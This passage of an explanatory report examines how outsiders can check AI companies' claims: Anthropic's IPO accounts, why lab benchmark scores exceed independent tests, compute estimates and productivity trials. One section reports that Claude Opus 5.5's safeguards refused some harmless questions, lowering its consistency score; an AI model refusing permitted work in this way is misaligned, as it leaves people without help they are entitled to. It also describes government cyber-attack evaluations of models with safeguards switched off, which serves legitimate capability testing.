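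Anthropic's letters to the SEC may explain why it considers itself the principal. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* expected this question to be a focus of the SEC's review, and Axios expected the letters to be made public. SEC staff publish such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends. SpaceX's appeared on 13 July, about a month after its shares began trading. If Anthropic's offering took place in Thanksgiving week, its letters could appear in late December at the earliest.

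### One half-year, three results

For the first six months of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, all from the same records. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives most of the figures needed to reconcile them.

| First half of 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,286 |
| Operating costs | −16,979 |
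| **Operating loss** | **−693** |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts | −72,388 |
| Other items | −7,667 |
| **Net loss** | **−80,748** |

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $100 million and can take repayment in shares that were worth $100 million when the loan was made. If the company's value then quadruples, Anthropic owes shares worth $400 million. Accounting rules treat the extra $300 million as a loss, although Anthropic pays no cash. The loss was so large because Anthropic's valuation had risen so much, to about $965 billion after its funding round in May.

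This charge also accounts for most of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025. OpenAI's net loss for that year was $60.4 billion, about $39 billion more than its operating loss, and Cape Fear Advisors attributed the gap to the same kind of charge. The charge should mostly end when the notes convert into shares. Until then, the auditor has to assess an estimate of the notes' value, which is harder to test than a sale because the notes have no daily market price.

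Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out about $2.3 billion of costs that are counted in its operating loss. According to Rijo, $2.2 billion of this is share-based pay and the rest is non-cash charitable contributions. Share-based pay reduces the other shareholders' part of the company, and without it Anthropic would probably have to pay higher salaries, so it is a cost even though, as companies often argue, it uses no cash. There is a better case for ignoring the charge on the notes, since it is little help in judging whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them.

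Of the three results, the operating loss is the best guide to the business itself, but it can change quickly. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The company's explanation, quoted by Rijo, was $5.0 billion of computing bought under expensive short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of share donations to match gifts by employees. Anthropic can leave the donations out of its adjusted profit, but the SEC's rules would make it hard to leave out the computing, which is a normal cash cost.

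The accounts also show that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half. A company can have an operating loss and a cash surplus at the same time because share-based pay is an expense that uses no cash and some customers pay in advance. An auditor can check the cash figure against bank records, so it depends less on judgment than profit does, but it can include payments for services the company still has to provide.

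### Investors who are also suppliers and resellers

Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. It also sells Anthropic computing power, under commitments that Dina put at $110 billion, and resells Claude to its cloud customers. Google is also an investor, supplier and reseller, and Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud reached $121.3 billion in November. These partners have little formal say in the company. Anthropic's registration statement describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

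When a cloud provider invests in an AI company, the money can return to the provider as sales. Suppose the provider invests $10 billion and the AI company spends all of it on the provider's computing. The provider then has $10 billion of new sales and still owns its shares in the AI company. An auditor could confirm that the cash moved and that the provider delivered the computing, and both companies' accounts could be correct. But no outside customer has paid for anything yet, and the provider might not have made the sale without its own investment.

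A circular deal of this kind inflates the cloud provider's sales, not the AI company's. The AI company's revenue becomes doubtful when its investors also buy its product. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two investors, SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million). In the simplest case, where a company pays its own customer and gets nothing separate in return, GAAP requires it to subtract the payment from revenue. When the payment buys computing, which is a separate product, the auditor has to judge whether the price was fair, and that is difficult when few other companies buy on that scale.

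Outsiders have less information than the auditor. Strauss and O'Reilly complained that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud partner or earns through each one. By early November, it also hadn't filed its computing contracts with them, although SEC rules require companies to disclose contracts on which they substantially depend. Strauss and O'Reilly also wanted the number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which Anthropic bills most usage. Without that number, investors can't tell how much of Anthropic's growth comes from heavier use and how much from price changes.

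Anthropic's revenue also depends on a few customers, though less than it did. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Dina. In the first nine months of 2026, five customers supplied a quarter, or about $8.3 billion. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. These figures may leave out resellers, because a company that uses the gross method normally treats the final user as its customer. A list of the biggest customers can therefore omit a cloud provider that handles far more of the revenue than any customer listed.

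*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that many of Anthropic's contracts also let customers reduce or stop their spending with little or no notice. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, or two months of revenue at July's run rate. Its own purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, came to $895.4 billion by November. Auditors can check that these contracts exist and that the accounts describe them properly, but they don't give an opinion on whether future sales will cover the commitments.

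### How long a chip lasts

When a company buys computing as a service, it records the cost as it receives the capacity. If it buys the chips, it spreads their price over the years it expects to use them (depreciation). Chips that cost $30 billion add $6 billion to annual costs if the company assumes a five-year life, but $10 billion if it assumes three years. The $4 billion annual difference is about three times Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026.

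This matters more to Anthropic than it used to. Strauss and O'Reilly reported that it mostly bought cloud services until recently, but now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. A company usually can't spread the cost of leased equipment over a period longer than the lease, but the chips may stop being worth using before the lease ends. If they become obsolete after three years, Anthropic will still owe two years of payments and may have to record a large loss at once.

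An auditor can compare the life a company assumes for its chips with resale prices and with how quickly the company replaced older chips. But nobody yet knows how a chip released this year will perform in its fifth year, so reasonable estimates differ. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of its own to five and a half.

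The move to leasing chips could also raise Anthropic's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) even if the company spent the same amount on computing. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, told Axios that he would look at this measure for a clearer view of Anthropic's profits. Cloud bills reduce EBITDA, but if the accounts treat a chip lease like a purchase, most of its cost appears as amortisation and interest, which EBITDA excludes.

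### Checking against other companies' filings

A company's publicly listed suppliers and investors have to publish some of their own records. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings from 1 January to 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, which had not yet publicly filed anything itself. Many came from investment funds that owned a stake, but some described contracts in detail.

SpaceX's prospectus, for example, disclosed that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month ($3.75 billion a quarter) for computing until May 2029, and that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. The SpaceX contract could account for three-quarters of this if Anthropic received the full capacity and counts a contract with 90 days' notice as short-term. The two documents are therefore compatible, although Anthropic's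 figure isn't broken down by supplier.

At $1.25 billion a month, the same contract would cost about $45 billion over three years, but Dina reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus in September listed up to $84.5 billion of capacity from xAI through 2029. New agreements over the summer may explain the increase, and a reader with both filings would know to look for them.

SEC staff also make such comparisons. On 29 May they asked SpaceX how it had decided whether to file the Anthropic agreement as a material contract. Strauss and O'Reilly's complaint about Anthropic's missing cloud contracts concerns the same requirement, applied to Anthropic as the buyer.

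Investors' filings are weaker evidence. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, as AllMind noted, because new investors had paid a higher price. The filing confirms that price, but those investors may have relied on Anthropic's own revenue figures when they agreed to it. Amazon's gain also need not match a loss in Anthropic's accounts, because Anthropic records a loss when its convertible notes rise in value but not when its ordinary shares do.

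Companies differ in how much they disclose about the same partner. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a vehicle that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It named Anthropic in its press release but referred only to "a customer" in its SEC filing. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings. Google includes its Anthropic contract in a total of hundreds of billions of dollars in future cloud sales.

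Most of these filings concern Anthropic's costs, which it has little reason to exaggerate. Its revenue is harder to check from filings. An auditor can ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft to confirm how much Claude they resell. If those companies published the figures, outsiders could check nearly half of Anthropic's revenue against records that Anthropic doesn't control.

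## Why do a lab's benchmark scores differ from outside tests?

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's sales directly, but anyone who pays for access to a released model can rerun a benchmark on it. The new score is sometimes much lower than the published one, even when the company didn't make its number up. The company may have reported the best of many results, or given the model more computing time than customers get. It may also have tested a version it never released, or one whose training data included the questions.

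### Picking the best result

Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60% on a certain type of question, and tests them all on a 500-question benchmark. Chance gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the company can expect a top score of about 63.4%. An outsider who tests the top-scoring variant on 500 new questions of the same type should expect 60%.

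This calculation assumes that luck affects each variant independently, which overstates the effect if the variants are very alike. If all ten always solve the same 250 questions, always fail another 150 and have an even chance on the remaining 100, luck affects only those 100. The standard deviation is then 1 point, and the best variant scores about 61.5%. Testing more variants increases the effect. With 27 of them, under the original assumption, the best would score about 64.4%.

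*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 unnamed models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site scores the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. If models A and B have scores a and b, A should win a share of their contests equal to 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)). A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the time.

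Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted ten private models from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43, including those on the site's separate image leaderboard.

To test how much a company could gain by publishing only its best score, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

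Their estimates for larger numbers of variants are less reliable. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another, but more variants can't produce a smaller gain. The simulated variants also differed in real quality, so part of either figure comes from finding a better model. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor of Meta and Google, and they say they began the study because the site was showing Cohere's model less often than rival models.

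Picking the best variant is ordinary product development if the company then releases that variant. Meta's case was worse because the Llama 4 Maverick entry it publicised was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Voters judged that entry fairly, but customers couldn't get it. Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not guarantee that the model on its leaderboard matched the one on sale.

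### Settings and model versions

In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, said it could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which every available model scored below 2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Chen described this as an internal result with "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, rather than during training.

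OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the released model and published its results on 18 April. The model scored about 10%. OpenAI explained that it had tuned the released version for speed, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025).

Extra computing can raise a score by that much without any change to the model. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers vary widely. It will usually fail with a single attempt, but if the tester runs 100 attempts and submits the most common answer, it will nearly always be right. A customer who pays for one attempt won't get that accuracy. Outsiders never learned exactly which methods produced the 25%.

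The model had also changed between December and April, and Epoch AI used a later, larger set of problems, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributed to the 15-point gap. OpenAI's figure was probably true by its own definition, and its December announcement had included a second, lower score close to the one Epoch AI later obtained. But headlines reported the higher score, and readers had little reason to expect the product to score less than half as much.

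Versions of a model can perform differently even when they share a name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The difference could be luck, because with ten attempts each, a newer version that was no better would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had solved, which makes a real improvement more likely.

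Outside testers also have to choose settings. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks frontier models can complete, measured by the time human experts need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This estimate was for an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A tester who allowed more tokens could get a different rate from the same models.

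### Who has seen the questions

FrontierMath's questions were secret so that no model could learn them from the internet, but OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the problems and solutions except for a holdout set that Epoch AI keeps for testing.

Epoch AI's November 2024 paper introducing the benchmark didn't mention OpenAI's funding, and Epoch AI hadn't clearly told the mathematicians it paid to write problems who the funder was. A revised version acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before that announcement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record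 with o3*, OpenAI's agreement not to train on them was only verbal.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but added that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" using the holdout, The Decoder reported. If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on the holdout, the developer's access has probably helped. The comparison is rough because, with 50 holdout problems and a true score of 25%, luck alone would typically move the result by 6 points in either direction.

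Epoch AI's April test is some indirect evidence in OpenAI's favour. If o3 had memorised the solutions, the released model would probably have retained many of them, but it solved only about 10% of the problems. Even a company that keeps its promise not to train on the answers can benefit from access, because it can try different settings and versions on the real questions and keep whichever does best. This biases the score upward, as in the example of the ten variants.

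Readers now get more warning. By January 2026, Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's results, had added a note beside the FrontierMath scores that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark. But keeping problems secret also makes scores harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that people who can't see the problems can't tell whether a model with a higher score got better at hard mathematics or just solved the problems that turned out to be easier than their writers thought.

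Secret questions can also contain mistakes that nobody outside notices. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The original benchmark had about 350 problems, so the revision affected roughly two in five. The corrections may not all have changed scores, but where the official answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem got no credit. If a tenth of a test's official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score only 90%. A company's score on the old version could therefore differ from an outsider's score on the new one, even for the same model.

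### Contamination

Contamination raises a score predictably. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark unaided and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of it, its expected score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60, or 64%. An outsider who runs the same questions can expect the same score, and so needs new questions to expose the contamination.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39.0% on a version that testers rebuilt from the previous three months' material, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt version offers some protection against contamination, because the model can't have trained on answers that nobody had yet published.

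It would be wrong to attribute the whole 61-point gap to contamination, because the new tasks may be harder. noze's explanation is that the old test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models. Memorised answers alone could explain the gap only if GPT-6 Astra knew the answer to every task it couldn't otherwise solve. Running an older model on both versions would help to separate the causes, provided it finished training before either set of answers became public. If its score also falls sharply, the new tasks are harder. If it does equally well on both, contamination becomes the more likely explanation for Astra's drop.

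Companies can also train on material that resembles a test without containing its questions. Companies with models on Chatbot Arena can collect the prompts visitors type, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. To measure the benefit, they trained versions of one model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its performance on other tasks little. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warned that models could become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

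### One good answer or sixteen

Most published scores give the share of questions a model answers correctly on one try. A business that automates a task needs the model to be right every time, including when a customer words the request slightly differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them.

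The questions came in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that might change the names or rearrange the picture. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which means sixteen correct answers in a row.

Occasional mistakes sharply lower a model's score on the sixteen-answer measure. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of its six runs. Its score for a single try is 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs avoid the wrong answer. The researchers then multiply the consistency scores of the four questions in the family.

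| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would answer correctly sixteen times in a row only 61% of the time. The real figures are higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. A model answers most questions correctly on every run and a few wrongly on every run, so repeating those questions doesn't lower its score further. Across all the models, about half the lost consistency came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from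 questions that it got right only sometimes.

Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points below it on consistency. A customer comparing launch tables might think the two models are close, then find that Opus 5.5 fails far more often in a repetitive job. Part of the gap arose because Opus 5.5's safeguards refused some harmless questions. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its consistency score to 67.4%.

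Settings also affected scores here. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on consistency when it did little reasoning and 67.6% when it did the most.

The results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of a group of earlier models had got it wrong. The questions weren't trivial for people either, as human volunteers working without a computer answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on single tries. The researchers work at Google and used one of its models as the grader, so the study is an outside test of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not of Google's. However, OpenAI's models took the top two places. Of the answers that the Google model marked wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 rated only 3% as possibly right.

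### Outside tests that supported the company

OpenAI's highest rating for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify in two ways, one of which is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November 2026.

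AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The network followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

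This is stronger support than a repeat of OpenAI's own tests would have been, because a repeat could have carried over the same flaws. AISI designed the network, ran the attempts and kept the records. Twelve successes out of twelve are also hard to explain by luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78% on this network would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

All twelve attempts were on one network, though, and the model might have failed on a different one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) listed other limits: AISI switched off the model's safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that the results don't describe the model as the public can use it. The setup error weakens the support for OpenAI's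 rating because the definition requires a well-defended target. Switching off the safeguards doesn't weaken that support, since the rating concerns what the model is able to do.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success in tests on real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the hardest category, "Elite". OpenAI's rating and Irregular's result can both be right, since a model may defeat some well-defended targets and fail against others. But a reader who saw only the Zero Energy result might overestimate GPT-6 Astra.

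AISI could run this test only because OpenAI gave it the model before release and without safeguards. The independent organisations that struggled to evaluate Claude Fable 5 had only ordinary access, with the safeguards on. Testers with different access are in effect testing different products, so a lower score in a public test doesn't contradict AISI's result. Companies also decide who gets special access, and some outside testers depend on them for money.

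### What public access can reach

METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are among the best-known independent testers of frontier models. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and Artificial Analysis runs its own set of benchmarks and measures models' speed and price. These testers can do much of this work with the same access that customers buy. They can choose the questions, repeat each one as often as their budget allows, give every company's model the same tools, and publish results that a company dislikes.

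Outside testers are especially useful for measuring trends, because an error in one test matters less over several years of models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's series, which uses different tasks, began rising 40% faster in October of that year. The two organisations agree that progress accelerated, but the size of the acceleration depends on the measure.

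A tester with only public access can't search a model's training data, find out how many variants the company discarded, or test unreleased models. METR has tested some models before release, but only by arrangement with the developer.

Unreleased models can be well ahead of the public ones. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three internal models, from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, the November model scored clearly higher on general capability than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI had published a similar chart that included an unreleased model two weeks earlier.

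Both charts show how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The usual measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ widely in what they can do.

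Outsiders can't measure perplexity in the same way, because the result depends on the company's test text, and customers normally get the finished model, while the charts describe the model before its later training. Outsiders can test the released models that appear on a chart and check whether they rank in the same order. If they do, that gives some reason to trust the measure, but it doesn't verify the points for unreleased models.

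Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing these figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That disadvantage is a reason to think the companies don't publish such figures only for advertising, but it doesn't make the figures accurate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs" and promises to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal data.

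### Estimates of training compute

Outsiders also have to guess how much computing a company used to train a model, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that researchers can estimate this figure from the hardware when a developer doesn't report it. For example, if 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their full speed, they would perform 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Doubling the number of chips would double the estimate, and companies rarely publish how many they used for a particular model.

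In December 2026, Anthropic said that people had typically overestimated the computing behind its models. According to 机器之心, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. The figure covers both pretraining and later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026).

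In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates, revised his guess for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had put it at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A common rule of thumb for pretraining reproduces that number:

training compute ≈ 6 × (parameters in use) × (tokens of training text)

Parameters are a model's weights, and large models often use only some of them for each token. Nesov had assumed 650 billion parameters in use and 120 tokens of text per parameter, which gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or 3.0 × 10^26. His new guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 0.7 × 10^26. These two modest-looking changes cut the estimate to about a quarter. Nesov chose the new values partly to fit Anthropic's statement, so they don't confirm that statement.

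The statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting it. Anthropic stands to gain from a low figure because it makes the company look efficient and because some proposed international agreements would monitor AI development by tracking computing power. Outsiders currently can't check Anthropic's correction any better than the estimates it corrects.

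Financial records don't show how much computing a company used to train a particular model. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total also covers answering customers' requests and running experiments. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of full speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or about 1.4% of the quarter's spending. A run ten times as large would still be only about a seventh of the total.

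## How well are claims about productivity and returns supported?

An auditor can trace a sale to a contract and a bank payment, but no equivalent records exist for a productivity gain. The gain is the difference between what a customer achieved with a product and what the customer would have achieved without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

### The missing comparison

Suppose an insurer pays $2 million a year for an AI system, and the staff who use it process 20% more claims than the year before. If the extra work is worth $5 million, the seller can advertise a return of 150%. But the insurer also simplified its claims form that year, and branches without the AI system processed 12% more claims than the year before. The system therefore accounts for only 8 of the 20 percentage points. Those 8 points are worth $2 million, so the insurer breaks even.

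Comparing branches that use the system with branches that don't can also mislead. If managers gave the system to their best branches first, those branches might have improved faster anyway. Choosing the branches by lottery solves this problem because the two groups then differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to make.

The seller can rarely do any of this. It has logs of how people use its product, but the customer holds the records of wages, errors and sales. Many customers don't record how long their staff spend correcting the system's work, and the manager who chose the system has a reason to call it a success.

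### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial for METR to test AI coding tools. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

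Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. Of the 246 tasks, 136 allowed it. Developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers defined the effect as:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

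Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so one that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts also predicted time savings, with economists forecasting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The raw gap in average times was larger, at 34%. The tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

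Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

A company that measured output in lines of code would have concluded that AI made the developers more productive, even though it slowed them down. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines for every hour they had forecast a task would take, which is roughly a quarter more per hour worked after allowing for the slowdown.

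The trial was small, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other kinds of work. They found signs that AI helped least where developers already knew the code well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial of 96 Google engineers, run by researchers who also worked at Google. It estimated that AI cut the time for one complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Both results can be right because the trials involved different people, tools and tasks.

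The trial's 19% figure is now out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The trial is still useful as evidence that experienced people can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up at all.

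### Why newer trials are harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR itself called the data unreliable. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned that people were presenting the results as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

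METR had trouble running the trial because developers had come to like AI tools. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 68, a 32% reduction. If the developer submits only the six tasks on which AI doesn't help, the trial will find no effect.

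METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, but didn't present this as a best guess.

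Working with agents also makes time hard to measure. If a developer supervises two agents for an hour and each finishes a task, each task took an hour by the clock but only half an hour of the developer's attention. Some developers told METR that they worked on unrelated tasks while an agent was running and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's guesses. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. These estimates can both be true. If an engineer uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but the chart is worth only two hours of the engineer's normal work, speed has risen tenfold while value has doubled.

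The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had each given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It found public work by only two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

METR's newest study design doesn't let developers choose their tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to speed up the same model-training program, and METR randomly assigned each person an AI model to use. Participants with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

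Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. But this also means the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from using AI at all. It also covers only one task, which has a clear score. There is good evidence that newer models save skilled people time on such tasks, but METR's work doesn't support a single multiplier for software development as a whole.

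### AI companies' figures on their own research

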